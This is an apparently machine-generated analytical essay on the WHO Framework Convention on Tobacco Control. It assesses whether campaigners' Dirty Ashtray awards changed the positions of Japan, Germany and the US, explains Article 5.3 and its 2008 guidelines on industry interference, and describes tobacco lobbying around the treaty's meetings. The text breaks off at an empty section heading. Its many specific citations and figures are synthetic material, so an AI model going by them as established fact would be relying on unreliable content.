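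Japan did not become an ally in later negotiations either. In February 2008 campaigners accused it of obstructing the protocol on illicit trade (Scoop, *Japan's obstructionist position on illicit trade protocol*), and they gave it that year's Dirty Ashtray award for the same reason. In November they said that it meant to weaken the guidelines on industry interference for state-owned tobacco companies (Citizen News, *Japan among 160 countries meeting to limit big tobacco's influence*, 2008). These are campaigners' accounts, but the Japanese government still owned half of a cigarette company, so after six years of bad publicity it had the same motive to protect that company as in 2002.

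### Germany: late consent

Germany was hostile to the treaty before the campaigners began giving out awards. At the 1996 World Health Assembly, it apparently described the proposed convention as "an unnecessary distraction" from WHO's work. Most of what is known about its position comes from *Tobacco industry attempts to influence and use the German government* (Grüning, Weishaar and colleagues, 2012). The researchers retrieved over 3,000 company documents using 198 search terms, coded 283 and used 74, most of them from BAT. To check the companies' account, they also read WHO's papers and every issue of the *Alliance Bulletin*.

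The decisive argument seems to have taken place in Germany in October 1999, a year before INB-1. The health ministry planned to consult the other ministries after the first meeting of the working group, which would have left it free to take its own position there. The cigarette manufacturers' association, the VdC, lobbied those other ministries, and the consultation took place before the meeting instead. The amount of opposition surprised the health ministry's officials. Against their wishes, the ministries agreed that Germany would support measures on health information, education, labelling and the contents of cigarettes, but not on advertising, prices, smuggling or duty-free sales. An industry observer noted that the German delegation was silent at the working group.

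Germany then helped to keep tax and agriculture out of the European Commission's mandate to negotiate on behalf of EU members. The VdC claimed the credit. The lobbyist who wrote this was reporting to the companies that paid the association, so the claim may be exaggerated, but the VdC certainly had good access. BAT's German company wrote in 2001 that it was "no problem at all" to meet the civil servants in charge and exchange documents with them.

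The industry also had someone in the negotiations through Peter Adams, a former Imperial Tobacco employee who attended the working group and the first four INB sessions for the International Organization for Standardization. He chaired its tobacco committee, and Germany's standards institute ran the committee's secretariat. WHO had kept tobacco companies out but admitted an organisation whose tobacco work those companies had long influenced.

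Germany's opposition also helped tobacco companies lobby other governments. In October 1999 a BAT manager sent details of the German position to a colleague in Central America and suggested that he pass them to delegates there as proof that a major government had serious reservations. This is a good argument for shaming Germany even if it was unlikely to listen, because a worse reputation in the talks would have made its example less useful to BAT.

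Germany received Dirty Ashtrays, but Grüning and colleagues report no sign that they affected the government. Domestic conditions were unfavourable to such pressure. The industry had contacts in the chancellor's office, which was sometimes closer to the companies than to the health ministry. In 2001 the health minister, who according to BAT considered the treaty a top priority, was replaced by one from whom BAT expected little pressure. Grüning and colleagues also describe German tobacco policy as isolated from the English-speaking scientific and policy world, which would make criticism in an international newsletter easier to ignore.

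The final obstacle was advertising. According to Global Health Watch, an alternative world health report, all three states argued that their constitutions did not permit a total ban. The International Advertising Association relied on a study of 50 constitutions for its free-speech argument at WHO's hearing, but the study had found that only Sweden's protected commercial speech. A later legal analysis disputed Germany's argument, concluding that a comprehensive ban would be compatible with its constitution.

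Germany agreed to the treaty only after Article 13 contained the constitutional exception. It signed on 24 October 2003 and ratified on 16 December 2004, six months after Japan. Cigarette advertising on German billboards remained legal until 2022.

Germany had given up much of its October 1999 position. The treaty has articles on prices, smuggling and advertising, all of which the ministries had wanted it to leave alone. But Germany received the last concession, and this explains its consent better than embarrassment does. When Germany made its own earlier concessions, it was being shamed, but it was also under pressure from other EU members and a large majority of states. The company papers cannot show which of these caused it to move. Nor can they show how much of its original position was due to lobbying, as Grüning and colleagues acknowledge, because Germany had opposed strict tobacco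 control for so long.

### The United States: a signature without ratification

The Dirty Ashtray award of May 2001 is a fair summary of the early American position. Gilmore and Collin thought critics were right to concentrate on the Bush administration, but considered Japan even more open in its opposition. The United States later resisted a total advertising ban and the clause that would have put health before trade.

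The United States joined the unanimous adoption of the treaty in May 2003 and signed it a year later, but it has never ratified the treaty and so is not a Party. Ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and no president has asked for it. Ten years after the signature, *Call to Action* (Mackey and colleagues, 2014) still urged the government to ratify.

The United States looks like the clearest failure of the three. Signing a treaty is easy for a government and ends a good deal of bad publicity, so if shaming had any effect here, it may have been to get the country to sign without ratifying.

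In 2009, however, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Mackey and colleagues consider the act compliant with the treaty and therefore able to serve as its implementing legislation. It banned "light", "low" and "mild" as descriptions of cigarettes, the terms at issue in the 2001 award. It also required graphic warnings on packs, which tobacco companies delayed with constitutional challenges. Japan, by contrast, had ratified the treaty within three months of signing it but had kept its warnings to text.

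Ratification is a poor measure of whether a government has given in to pressure. It would make Japan, which ratified the treaty, a success and the United States, which did not, a failure, though a smoker comparing the two countries' laws might well conclude the opposite. Nothing suggests that the 2001 award caused the 2009 act of Congress, which had its own domestic history.

### Other explanations

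The tobacco companies' lobbying is the most obvious rival explanation for how these governments behaved, but the companies looked for governments that were already sympathetic. Philip Morris at first listed Germany, Denmark, Turkey and France as potentially supportive, according to Weishaar and colleagues. Heavy lobbying in an obstructive country therefore does not show that the lobbying made it obstructive. The awards raise the same problem, since the FCA gave Dirty Ashtrays to delegations because they were obstructive. A simple count would show the most-shamed governments to be the least cooperative, but that would not show that shaming backfires.

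Judith Mackay, a physician who campaigned for tobacco control in Asia for decades, had another explanation for the treaty's strength. She thought the overbearing behaviour of a few powerful states had united the others against them. This fits what happened in Africa and South-East Asia, where governments coordinated closely and refused to accept weaker wording. If she is right, the powerful states could have lost ground because they were outnumbered, without ever feeling ashamed.

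The awards could still have had some effect under Mackay's explanation. A delegate from a small country could experience American pressure at first hand, but would often have learnt from the *Bulletin* how the United States was treating other countries. If so, the awards mainly influenced the governments that did not receive them, by giving the majority a common opponent and some confidence that others were holding firm. This is plausible and would explain why the targets changed so little while the treaty improved on advertising, but there is little evidence for it. The studies of Japan and Germany cover the governments that campaigners criticised, and nobody seems to have asked delegates from countries such as Zambia or Palau whether a Dirty Ashtray for Japan made any difference to them.

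The research also comes from a small circle. Assunta held a position at the FCA, and Gilmore and Collin, who criticised Germany in the BMJ during the talks, were among the researchers who studied its conduct ten years later. Their documents are real and public, but people who took part in a campaign are more likely to ask how the obstructive states behaved than whether the campaign's own methods worked.

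A better test would compare governments with similar tobacco interests, some with awards and some without, and check whether their proposals changed afterwards. WHO's summary records would allow part of this, since they could be used to date Japan's proposals by session. But they cover only the formal meetings, and governments settled the hardest questions of INB-6 in informal ones.

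## What Article 5.3 and its 2008 guidelines say

Article 5.3 places a permanent duty on every Party, whereas the awards put pressure on particular governments only while campaigners kept giving them out. The article is one sentence: in "setting and implementing" their public health policies on tobacco control, Parties "shall act to protect" those policies from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the tobacco industry, "in accordance with national law". In 2008 the Parties agreed on guidelines that turn this sentence into practical advice for ministries.

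### From the negotiations to Durban

Resolution WHA54.18 had only urged governments to be alert to the industry's efforts to subvert their policies. The treaty's preamble repeats this, and Article 5.3 adds a duty for governments to protect their policies from those efforts. *A life-saving precedent* (Mulvey, 2010) explains that the negotiators expected the companies to use their economic and political power against every measure in the treaty. Kathy Mulvey worked for Corporate Accountability International (formerly Infact), so this is a campaigner's explanation, but it is consistent with the resolution.

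NATT had documented industry pressure on delegates, and Palau had pressed for a safeguard. The article's supporters are easier to identify than the person who wrote it. Palau's part in the guidelines is better documented. Coalition for Tobacco Free Palau's *2021 Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2021) describes the country as a key facilitator of the drafting in 2007 and 2008. Palau had fewer than 18,000 people, but it had recent experience of industry attempts to influence policy. In the mid-2000s Philip Morris offered to help the government draft its tobacco law and made a similar offer to a senator, and both declined. The company also sold packs with health warnings in Palauan before any law required them, and the coalition suspects it did so to win goodwill.

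At COP1 in 2006, the Parties listed Article 5.3 among the articles that needed guidelines, according to a briefing by the Framework Convention Alliance (2007). COP2 set up a working group a year later. In such groups, representatives of the Parties drafted the text with invited experts and accredited observers, including NGOs, and the other Parties then commented (WHO, 2017). Campaigners who had stood outside the drafting room at INB-6 could therefore help write the guidelines.

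The draft went to COP3 in Durban, South Africa, in November 2008. Many campaigners and delegates feared that a fight over industry interference would hold up the rest of the agenda, according to Corporate Accountability's *The bedrock of global tobacco treaty (and global policy) progress* (2022). Mulvey and her colleague Yul Francisco Dorado argued the opposite at an FCA training session and, a few days later, to the delegates. Caleb Otto, a Palauan physician and politician, rallied governments. A front group flew in tobacco farmers to demonstrate across the road. Dorado's child wrote this account, so it may overstate the effect of Mulvey's and Dorado's speeches.

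The Parties adopted the guidelines unanimously. David Simpson, reporting for the journal *Tobacco Control*, wrote that Japan, Germany and China objected to some of the meeting's decisions, but did not specify which ones. BAT's press release opened with "Extreme regulation" and mentioned extremism seven more times in two pages. Simpson took the industry's protests as the most reliable sign that the decisions would work, but they are a weak sign because a company may also protest at a rule that only damages its reputation.

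### The article, phrase by phrase

"Setting and implementing" covers both writing a rule and enforcing it. Governments must guard against a company weakening a health warning, whether by lobbying the minister who drafts it or by later persuading inspectors to overlook faulty packs. The duty covers only public health policies on tobacco control, so it would not normally apply to a dispute about a cigarette factory's drains. It also covers tobacco taxes, even though finance ministries set them, because the treaty treats higher prices as a way to reduce smoking.

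"Shall act to protect" obliges governments to act but lets them choose how. A government could comply through a statute, a code of conduct or instructions to its staff. Doing nothing would breach the treaty, but a breach would be harder to prove if the government had adopted a weak code. The article also does not guarantee a result, so a successful lobbying campaign does not by itself prove that the government failed in its duty.

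The companies' "commercial" interest is in selling tobacco. "Other vested interests" is vaguer, and plausibly includes things like a company's reputation or its friendships with officials. The treaty defines the tobacco industry as manufacturers, wholesale distributors and importers. That definition leaves out farmers, shopkeepers and public relations firms, although the guidelines also cover, "as appropriate", organisations and individuals who work to further the industry's interests. Because the article refers to interests, not misconduct, a government has to protect its policy from the interests of even a company that lobbies honestly and openly.

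"In accordance with national law" allows each country to use its own legal instruments. It also preserves existing rights, so tobacco companies can still petition the government if the constitution lets anyone do so, and ministries must still consult them if a statute requires consulting the businesses that a rule affects. However, the phrase is about how a Party acts, and reading it as permission not to act would make "shall" meaningless.

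### What the article does not forbid

Health campaigners often describe Article 5.3 as a ban on contact or participation. For example, Corporate Accountability's *Parties should submit Declaration-of-Interest forms to protect against industry interference* (2025) says that the article, its guidelines and two clauses of a later protocol "prohibit the tobacco industry from having any role in policymaking". Academic papers also blur the difference between the treaty and the guidelines. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) attributes the phrase about an "irreconcilable conflict" to the article, but it comes from the guidelines.

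Article 5.3 does not mention meetings, consultations or committees. It imposes duties only on governments, so a company that lobbies a minister does not violate it. Companies can still answer public consultations, write to officials, testify at hearings, argue in the press and sue the government. Tobacco companies fought plain packaging in court and under trade agreements after the article was in force, and nobody could have used it to stop them from filing.

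The guidelines are much stricter, but they too assume that officials and companies will sometimes need to talk. Recommendation 6.3 comes closest to restricting speech. Under it, governments should not let tobacco companies publicise their charitable or "socially responsible" activities, except where the law requires them to report the spending. The Parties reasoned that such publicity is a form of advertising, which the treaty already restricts under Article 13. The recommendation does not cover a company's arguments against a draft law.

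The Parties later used a treaty to restrict contact directly. In 2012 they adopted a protocol on illicit trade, which includes a system for tracking packs from the factory onward. According to Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*, the authorities that take part in this system may deal with the industry "only to the extent strictly necessary". This limit is binding only on states that have joined the protocol, and it covers only the tracking system.

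### Four principles and eight recommendations

The guidelines, in the text that WHO publishes, begin with four principles:

1. The industry's interests and those of public health policy are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict".
2. Governments should be accountable and transparent when they deal with the industry or with those who further its interests.
3. Governments should require the same accountability and transparency of the industry.
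4. Governments should not give tobacco companies incentives to set up or run their businesses, because their products are lethal.

Most of the recommendations depend on the first principle, that the tobacco industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health policy. If the conflict were only occasional, a government could treat tobacco companies like other businesses and be careful when it arose. The Parties based the principle on the product, which is addictive, causes disease and death, and makes people poorer. When a policy leads people to smoke less, the companies lose sales.

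Mulvey goes further and argues that whatever is good for tobacco profits is by definition bad for public health. That is too strong, since a cigarette maker and a health ministry may both want counterfeit cigarettes off the market. But tobacco companies have colluded with smugglers, as Simpson points out, so a company in charge of tracking packs could hide its own part in the smuggling. Under the protocol, governments may not delegate their obligations to the industry.

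Heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco instead of burning it, are a harder case because companies present them as a way to reduce harm. If smokers switched to a much safer product, both the companies and the health ministry would benefit. *Heated tobacco products* (2018) argues that governments must not take part in industry-led "harm reduction". Even if the products were safer, the companies would still want to sell them to people who had never smoked, which a ministry would not want. The principle makes most sense as a permanent reason for caution, and it does not have to mean that a company and a health ministry disagree about everything.

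The table gives one concrete measure for each of the eight recommendations, with its number in the guidelines.

| Recommendation | One measure for governments |
|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of tobacco's harms and of industry interference | Warn officials and the public that the industry works through front groups (1.2) |
| 2. Limit contact and make it transparent | Publish records of any meetings (2.2) |
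| 3. Reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements | Refuse draft laws written by or with the industry (3.4) |
| 4. Avoid conflicts of interest among officials | Keep industry employees off committees that set tobacco or public health policy (4.8) |
| 5. Require transparent and accurate information | Penalise companies that supply false or misleading information (5.4) |
| 6. "Denormalize" and regulate "socially responsible" activities, meaning stop treating them as ordinary good works | Do not accept the industry's contributions, except payments that the law, a legal settlement or a binding agreement requires (6.4) |
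| 7. Give no preferential treatment | Grant no preferential tax exemptions (7.3) |
| 8. Treat state-owned companies like the rest | Separate the management of the state's tobacco business from tobacco policy (8.2) |

Some measures are much stricter than others. Officials should accept no gifts from the industry and should sell any direct interests in it. But for a specified period after leaving office, officials who plan to take a job with a tobacco company only have to inform the ministry. Governments can either ban political donations from the industry or require full disclosure, taking their constitutions into account.

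Preferential treatment of the industry is not always obvious. A 2017 public audit in Palau found that customs and revenue officials had improperly let certain tobacco importers pay their taxes in instalments without interest. Importers of other goods could get similar agreements, so the arrangement was not clearly a privilege, but it was still a benefit, and recommendation 7.1 covers both.

### How binding the guidelines are

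Article 5.3 binds every Party. The Conference of the Parties adopted the guidelines by decision, and almost every measure in them begins with "Parties should". The introduction encourages governments to follow them "to the extent possible in accordance with their national law". Simpson reported at the time that the guidelines were not legally binding.

The guidelines still have some legal weight. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) argues that a Party must take them into account when working out its obligations, because Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. Article 31 provides another argument, since it requires that anyone interpreting a treaty consider later agreements between the parties about its meaning. The Parties adopted the guidelines unanimously and repeated the language about irreconcilable conflict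 in their 2024 Panama Declaration. However, governments usually choose the word "encouraged" to avoid an obligation.

So a government can probably depart from a single recommendation without breaching the treaty, as long as it protects its policy in some other way. For example, a government that let officials meet tobacco companies freely but published full transcripts within a day would fall short of the guidelines but would still be acting to protect its policy. A government that followed none of the recommendations and had no substitute for them would struggle to explain how it was protecting its policy.

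A country can also write the recommendations into national law, which binds its officials whatever the legal status of the guidelines. Sy (2025), in *Handbook on the Implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3*, gives the example of Botswana's Tobacco Control Act of 2021, which requires officials to hold any meetings with tobacco companies in public and to publish the minutes.

### A request for a meeting

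Suppose a cigarette company writes to a health ministry that has published a draft rule to enlarge the health warnings on packs. The company asks to discuss the rule in private and offers to pay for a programme to discourage teenagers from smoking.

The official should first find out who is asking, and can ask who is funding the request. The guidelines also cover those who work to further the industry's interests, so they could apply even if the letter came from a retailers' association or a consultancy. Canada's 2025 guidance requires federal employees to check for connections to the industry and fill in a conflict-of-interest form.

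Under recommendation 2.1, governments should deal with the industry "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" to regulate it and its products effectively. An official therefore needs a regulatory reason for the contact, and should have no more contact than that reason requires. A company's wish to explain why it dislikes larger warnings is not enough, because it can do that in the public consultation. The ministry might, however, need to know how long a factory takes to replace its printing equipment. A meeting is unnecessary if a written answer would settle the matter, but a meeting about that point may be justified if the answer is technical and unclear.

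The guidelines do not define "strictly necessary", which leaves much to the official's judgment. Two careful officials could reach different conclusions about the same letter. A written explanation of the decision would at least let others check it.

If the ministry meets the company, it should do so in public where possible, or else announce the meeting and publish a record. A short agenda would keep a discussion of printing equipment from becoming one about whether to have the rule. The Canadian guidance requires that two officials attend any such meeting to listen, and that a public summary follow. This makes it difficult for the company to claim later that an official promised something. But officials who take "listen-only" too literally may not question a doubtful claim, and asking questions is often the best reason to meet.

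The company might bring its own version of the rule, or offer a voluntary code if the ministry drops the rule. The official should decline both under recommendations 3.3 and 3.4, but can read the company's objections to the ministry's draft. The distinction is not perfectly clear, since "delete paragraph four" is both a comment and a piece of drafting. A sensible approach is to consider the company's reason and leave the wording to the ministry.

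The guidelines clearly rule out the youth programme. Recommendation 3.2 bars industry involvement in youth and public education on tobacco, and 6.4 bars the government from accepting the money. Such an offer counts as a conflict of interest even though the company has asked for nothing in return, and the ban applies however good the programme is. The guidelines exempt payments that the law requires, so the government can still tax tobacco companies to fund youth education, without giving them a say in the programme or credit for it.

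Afterwards the company might announce that it is "working with" the ministry on youth smoking. The ministry should correct this publicly, since governments should prevent or correct any impression of a partnership. If the company sues over the final rule, government lawyers will have to deal with its lawyers.

*Supporting Pacific Island Countries to Strengthen Their Resistance to Tobacco Industry Interference* describes how staff of the tobacco company SITCO arrived unannounced at the Solomon Islands health ministry to discuss a tobacco law that was about to pass. The company argued in the national newspaper that the law would harm the economy and jobs, and the ministry defended the law there. The paper cites the visit as proof that officials need explicit rules for such contacts. A written rule lets a junior official turn away an executive without having to make the decision personally.

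### If the company belongs to the state

The official should give a state-owned company the same answers. The guidelines apply to private companies, state companies and mixtures of the two, so they cover Japan Tobacco. Campaigners had accused Japan of wanting weaker guidelines for such companies, but the final text contains no general exemption.

In practice, the health ministry will find it harder to keep its distance from a state-owned tobacco company than from a private one, because the state company's managers may have government colleagues they can talk to without requesting a meeting. Under recommendation 8.2, the government should separate the people who manage the tobacco business from those who set tobacco policy. A message about the packaging rule from the company's supervisors to the health ministry should therefore count as contact with the industry and go on the record, even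 if it arrives as an internal memo.

The separation cannot be complete, because both groups answer to the same cabinet. The guidelines also allow a ministry that manages the state's shares to keep that financial interest. A finance minister worried about the state's dividends can still argue in cabinet against larger health warnings, and rules about meetings with companies would not prevent this.

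### If the request goes to the finance ministry

A tobacco company that expects the health ministry to refuse it may write to the finance ministry instead and warn of lost tax revenue. The same rules apply there, because the state as a whole is the Party to the treaty and the guidelines cover every branch of government that could affect tobacco control. The finance official should apply the same test, make a record, and probably forward the letter to the health ministry.

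However, finance ministries have more legitimate reasons to talk to tobacco companies, because they collect tobacco taxes and customs officers inspect shipments. A meeting about how to file an excise return could easily be necessary for regulation. If the company then brings up the packaging rule, the official should end that part of the conversation.

The rule is easiest to avoid outside health ministries. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that the industry targets politicians and civil servants in other parts of government, who know little about Article 5.3 and have other goals to meet. The German manufacturers had done the same in 1999. In 2018 the Parties encouraged one another to require compliance from all relevant parts of government, not only the health sector, which suggests that many did not yet require it.

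### Do affected businesses have a right to be heard?

People who must obey a rule should normally have a chance to comment on it first. They may know something the ministry does not, and they are more likely to accept a decision if somebody has listened to them. Larger warnings also take up space that a company uses for its trademark.

Article 5.3 is compatible with most of this. A right to be heard does not include a right to a private meeting, a seat on the committee or a hand in the drafting. The company in the example can make all its arguments in the public consultation, where health groups and rival companies can respond. The article does not remove any stronger right the company has under national law, such as a right to a hearing before it loses its licence.

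According to *Heated tobacco products*, a government that accepts the industry as a "stakeholder" in dealing with the tobacco epidemic is in breach of Article 5.3. If "stakeholder" means a partner with a share in the decision, this is a fair summary of the guidelines, though perhaps not of the treaty. But many governments use the word for anyone a policy affects, and a ministry does not breach Article 5.3 by reading a tobacco company's submission.

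The remaining objection is that the treatment is unequal. A health charity may meet privately with the ministry, sit on its advisory committee and suggest wording for the rule, while a tobacco company may not. Charities can be wrong too, which was Gregory Jacob's complaint about the NGOs at the treaty talks. A ministry that hears only one side in detail may set a deadline that no printer can meet.

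The argument for treating charities and tobacco companies unequally is that a charity may exaggerate but shares the policy's aim, while a company stands to lose money if the policy succeeds. Stella Bialous, a tobacco control researcher, argued in a presentation for WHO (2025) that Article 5.3 is right to single out the tobacco industry as a threat to agreed health goals, given its past interference. I find this convincing as a reason to keep companies off committees, but less convincing as a reason to ignore the facts they supply. The guidelines mostly follow this distinction, since they let officials seek the information they need from companies, and they recommend penalties for companies that lie.

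Businesses and individuals with no connection to the tobacco industry have a better complaint. Philip Morris International has protested that a "misreading" of Article 5.3 shuts them out too. The company has an interest in saying so, but the risk is real. The guidelines refer to those who "further the interests" of the industry, and an overcautious official could apply that phrase to any farmer or shopkeeper who opposes a tobacco rule. Officials can tell a front group from independent farmers by asking who funds and directs the organisation. A farmer who agrees with Philip Morris about a tax but takes no money from it is only expressing a personal opinion.

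## The treaty's own meetings since 2006: who is kept out and who is shamed

The guidelines advise ministries to limit contact with tobacco companies, and the Parties have had to decide how far to do the same at their own meetings. The Conference of the Parties (COP) first met in 2006 and now usually meets every two years. Under Rule 32 of its rules of procedure, sessions are public unless the Parties restrict them, and the Parties must apply the rule in line with Article 5.3. Until 2009, they had never used Rule 32 to remove the tobacco industry.

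### The vote of July 2009

In the summer of 2009, seven months after adopting the guidelines, governments met in Geneva for the third round of talks on the illicit trade protocol. According to Mulvey's *A life-saving precedent*, 48 of the 52 public badges that the treaty's Secretariat issued on the first full day went to tobacco industry representatives. Several of them chatted with delegates over drinks at the welcome reception. At a nearby hotel, Philip Morris International (PMI) held closed meetings to show delegates its system for tracking cigarette packs. The protocol was likely to require such a system, so PMI had a good deal to gain if governments liked its version.

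On the Wednesday evening the delegates met in closed session and voted to exclude the public, but not NGO observers, for the rest of the week. Governments had taken every earlier decision under the treaty by consensus, but requiring consensus here would have let a single government keep the industry in the room. The vote did not affect seven people from the tobacco business who had come as delegates. Japan had sent two people involved in managing its tobacco interests, Vietnam two members of the Vietnam Tobacco Association, and China three representatives of its state tobacco company.

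Jordans (2009), in *Cigarette companies kicked out of tobacco meeting*, quoted a Mexican health official who feared that the companies would interfere in the negotiations. PMI's spokesman called the decision to remove them a "dangerous precedent" for the UN. BAT's spokesman argued that governments could defeat smuggling only by cooperating directly with the industry, and blamed Mulvey's organisation for starting the debate. Mulvey replied that the talks remained transparent because NGOs and reporters could still attend. That was a reasonable answer in 2009, when nearly all the "public" worked for one industry, but it fits some later meetings less well.

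### Closing the gallery

At COP5 in Seoul in 2012, the Parties kept the public out of the closing plenary, according to *Interpol denied observer status at WHO anti-tobacco meeting in Seoul* (2012), a report in the industry trade magazine Tobacco Reporter. Two years later, in Moscow, they cleared the gallery on the first day of COP6.

The most detailed account of that decision comes from a leaked email that PMI executive Chris Koddermann sent to colleagues. Koddermann (2014) reported that Australia proposed admitting people who signed a declaration that neither they nor their organisations had ties to the tobacco industry. Other Parties replied that nobody could check such declarations and that it would be better to exclude everyone. No government objected, and the public left. Reporters could stay at first. According to TheBlaze's *A UN Body Just Held a Secret Vote to Raise the Price* (2014),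 officials told them the next day that they too were members of the public and removed them, shortly before the Parties adopted guidelines on tobacco taxes. TheBlaze is a conservative American outlet with little sympathy for the treaty.

Vera Luiza da Costa e Silva, who then headed the Secretariat, later gave a practical reason for the ban in Reuters' *Inside Philip Morris’ campaign to subvert the global anti-smoking treaty* (2017). Tobacco executives had used public badges to enter the building, then started borrowing badges from delegates they knew. People willing to do that would probably also sign a false declaration, so the doubts about Australia's plan were sensible. Closing the gallery did not end the problem, as tobacco representatives registered as journalists at COP8 in 2018, according to Corporate Accountability.

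Japan Tobacco International complained in 2014 that the Parties were using Article 5.3 as an excuse to shut out legitimate businesses, experts and some of the media (Tobacco Reporter, *‘Blatant lack of transparency’ at COP6*, 2014). Campaigners deny that the meetings take place behind closed doors. Génération Sans Tabac's *COP11* points out that accredited journalists attend, as do health organisations and civil society observers without industry ties. The Secretariat also publishes verbatim records of the plenary meetings. But the Parties debate the substance mostly in two committees, and citizens who want to know what their government said there depend largely on reporters and on NGOs that already support the treaty. A public video feed of the committees would answer much of the complaint while still keeping lobbyists out of the meetings.

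### Which organisations may observe

Accredited observers are the only outsiders with a lasting place at the COP. In *Assessing sector representation of non-state actors within the World Health Organisation*, Sircar, Yadav and Bialous (2021) reviewed the official records from COP1 to COP8 and found that 43 organisations applied for observer status from COP2 onward, of which the Parties admitted 17. The Parties admitted all six applicants at COP2 and COP3, but only 11 of the 37 after that.

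The Parties have refused observer status not only to applicants with links to the tobacco industry but also to tobacco control groups that worked in too small an area and to organisations that had not completed their forms. Since 2018 they have had written criteria. An NGO fails if its activities are purely national, or if it has accepted money from the tobacco industry, has a vested interest in it or is affiliated with it. For COP11, two intergovernmental organisations and eight NGOs applied. The Bureau, a small committee of officers elected by the Parties, recommended admitting three and rejecting seven, including the Turkish Green Crescent Society and an anti-litter group called No More Butts. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025) gives five possible grounds for the seven rejections but does not match them to particular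 applicants. This is unfair to a group rejected only for working in one country, since readers may assume that it took tobacco money.

The hardest case has been Interpol, the international police organisation, which had an obvious interest in cigarette smuggling. The Parties refused it in 2012 because PMI had donated money for its work against illicit trade, and refused it again in Moscow in 2014. At the Moscow meeting they also rejected the World Farmers Organization, which some delegates suspected of being a front for the industry, and deferred the East African Community, a bloc of states, over similar worries. Koddermann's email records no Party speaking in favour of Interpol or the farmers. By refusing Interpol, the Parties lost some expertise on smuggling, but they also showed other public bodies that accepting a cigarette company's donation could get them excluded, which may have been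 worth more.

The NGOs that do get in are a narrow group. From COP3 onward, only 11 to 13 attended each session, and most were health organisations based in the United States or Europe. Sircar and colleagues found just one, the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance, that was both based in poorer countries and focused on them. UN agencies for children, women and labour were also mostly absent. This criticism deserves attention because the researchers support the treaty and want the tobacco industry kept out. They acknowledge that the numbers understate the range of voices, since the Framework Convention Alliance alone represented more than 500 organisations in over 100 countries. They add that some groups may not have wanted to attend.

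### The delegates whom nobody vets

Governments choose their own delegates, so a tobacco company barred from the meetings can still try to influence whom they send. At COP8 the Parties adopted a measure meant to make such influence visible, after failing to reach consensus on a similar proposal in 2016. The draft, WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers*, contained separate declaration-of-interest forms for Parties, other states, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. Members of the public and the media had already filled in such a form at earlier sessions.

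Corporate Accountability says the Parties decided to require declarations from themselves and everyone else. Devex's *At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry tactics*, written during COP8, reported that the draft made the form compulsory only for NGOs. In later practice, declarations appear to have been voluntary for governments, which leaves NGOs, who have no vote, facing the strictest disclosure rule. At COP10 in 2024, three of WHO's six regions were still urging the others to submit declarations, and Corporate Accountability was still campaigning for this in 2025.

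Declarations would also miss influence that doesn't depend on financial ties. A finance official who has never taken money from a cigarette company can truthfully declare no interest and still argue for the company's position, either from conviction or because the ministry has heard from nobody else. Before COP11, BAT, PMI and a PMI subsidiary attended a meeting that Honduras's foreign ministry had called to coordinate the country's position, according to TobaccoTactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*. The ministry announced this on a government website, which was transparent, as the guidelines ask, but it is hard to see how the meeting was "strictly necessary" for regulating tobacco. Cruz (2025) reported in *‘Tobacco industry-friendly’ officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference* that critics also objected to the Philippine delegation that year.

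### Philip Morris International in Moscow and New Delhi

Reuters gave the fullest account of how a company works around the rules. Its reporters obtained thousands of pages of PMI documents from 2009 to 2016, including emails, presentations and lobbying plans, and did interviews and other reporting in 14 countries. PMI had some 600 corporate affairs executives, while the treaty's Secretariat had 19 staff.

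For COP6 in Moscow, PMI set up a "Coordinating Room" with seats for 42 people. On the last day Koddermann congratulated a team of 33. The main success he claimed was a weaker decision on trade, which he called "a tremendous outcome". An early draft had asked Parties to support efforts to exclude tobacco from trade agreements, which PMI had used to challenge packaging laws. The final decision only reminded Parties that they could take health into account when negotiating such agreements.

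The documents do not show whether PMI brought this about, or how. Koddermann was reporting success to colleagues, and governments had rejected a health-over-trade clause in 2003 partly for reasons of their own. Nuntavarn Vichit-Vadakan, a Thai delegate who chaired one of the committees in Moscow, told Reuters that the delegates had genuinely disagreed on some issues and that lobbying would not have determined the outcome. PMI also lost on tax in Moscow, where the guidelines came to include WHO's recommendation of a minimum tax of 70%, which the company had opposed.

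PMI also had a longer-term aim of changing who attended. A 2014 presentation included a proposal to "move tobacco issues away" from health ministries, and a PMI executive, Andrew Cave, confirmed that the company tried to persuade governments to alter their delegations. Reuters classified almost 3,500 delegates from the first seven sessions. In 2006 there were more than six health delegates for every finance-related one, and by 2016 there were just over three. PMI wanted this shift but may not have caused it. Parties spent much of those years on taxes and smuggling, and Cave reasonably said that a health ministry is not the obvious place to find an expert on either. The treaty covers tobacco taxes, so a government that takes it seriously will send someone who understands them.

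Vietnam is the most detailed example. It sent four delegates to COP1, none from a finance or trade ministry. In Moscow it had 13, with at least four from finance-related ministries, including the chief delegate. Notes by NGO observers show that the delegation often took the same positions as PMI, for instance on illicit sales and trade disputes. On the day the meeting ended, PMI's representative in Vietnam emailed Koddermann about a "debrief lunch" with the delegation. In late 2015, Da Costa e Silva wrote to Vietnam's prime minister, asking him to exclude tobacco employees from the delegation and warning that it might otherwise be "unable to play a full part in discussions". For COP7 in New Delhi in 2016, Vietnam sent 11 people, six from health agencies, with a health official in charge.

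This was a clear improvement on paper, but on the second day in New Delhi a Reuters reporter saw a senior member of the new delegation leave the conference centre and get into a van with the same PMI executive. PMI had based its team at a hotel an hour away and had not tried to register with the other tobacco companies. Cave at first denied that PMI ran a formal campaign around the conferences. He later confirmed the meetings with Vietnam and said they had complied with Vietnamese law and the company's own rules. Vietnamese law may well have allowed the meetings, but Article 5.3's reference to national law does not release a government from its duty to act.

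Cave also told Reuters that delegates were reluctant to meet PMI openly because they feared anti-smoking groups would name and shame them. He had an interest in blaming the campaigners for his company's secrecy, but his account is still useful evidence about the awards and the publicity around them because it comes from an opponent. Fear of exposure seems to have made contact with the industry embarrassing for individual delegates, and it moved at least some of that contact to places where nobody would record it.

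### What COP11 decided

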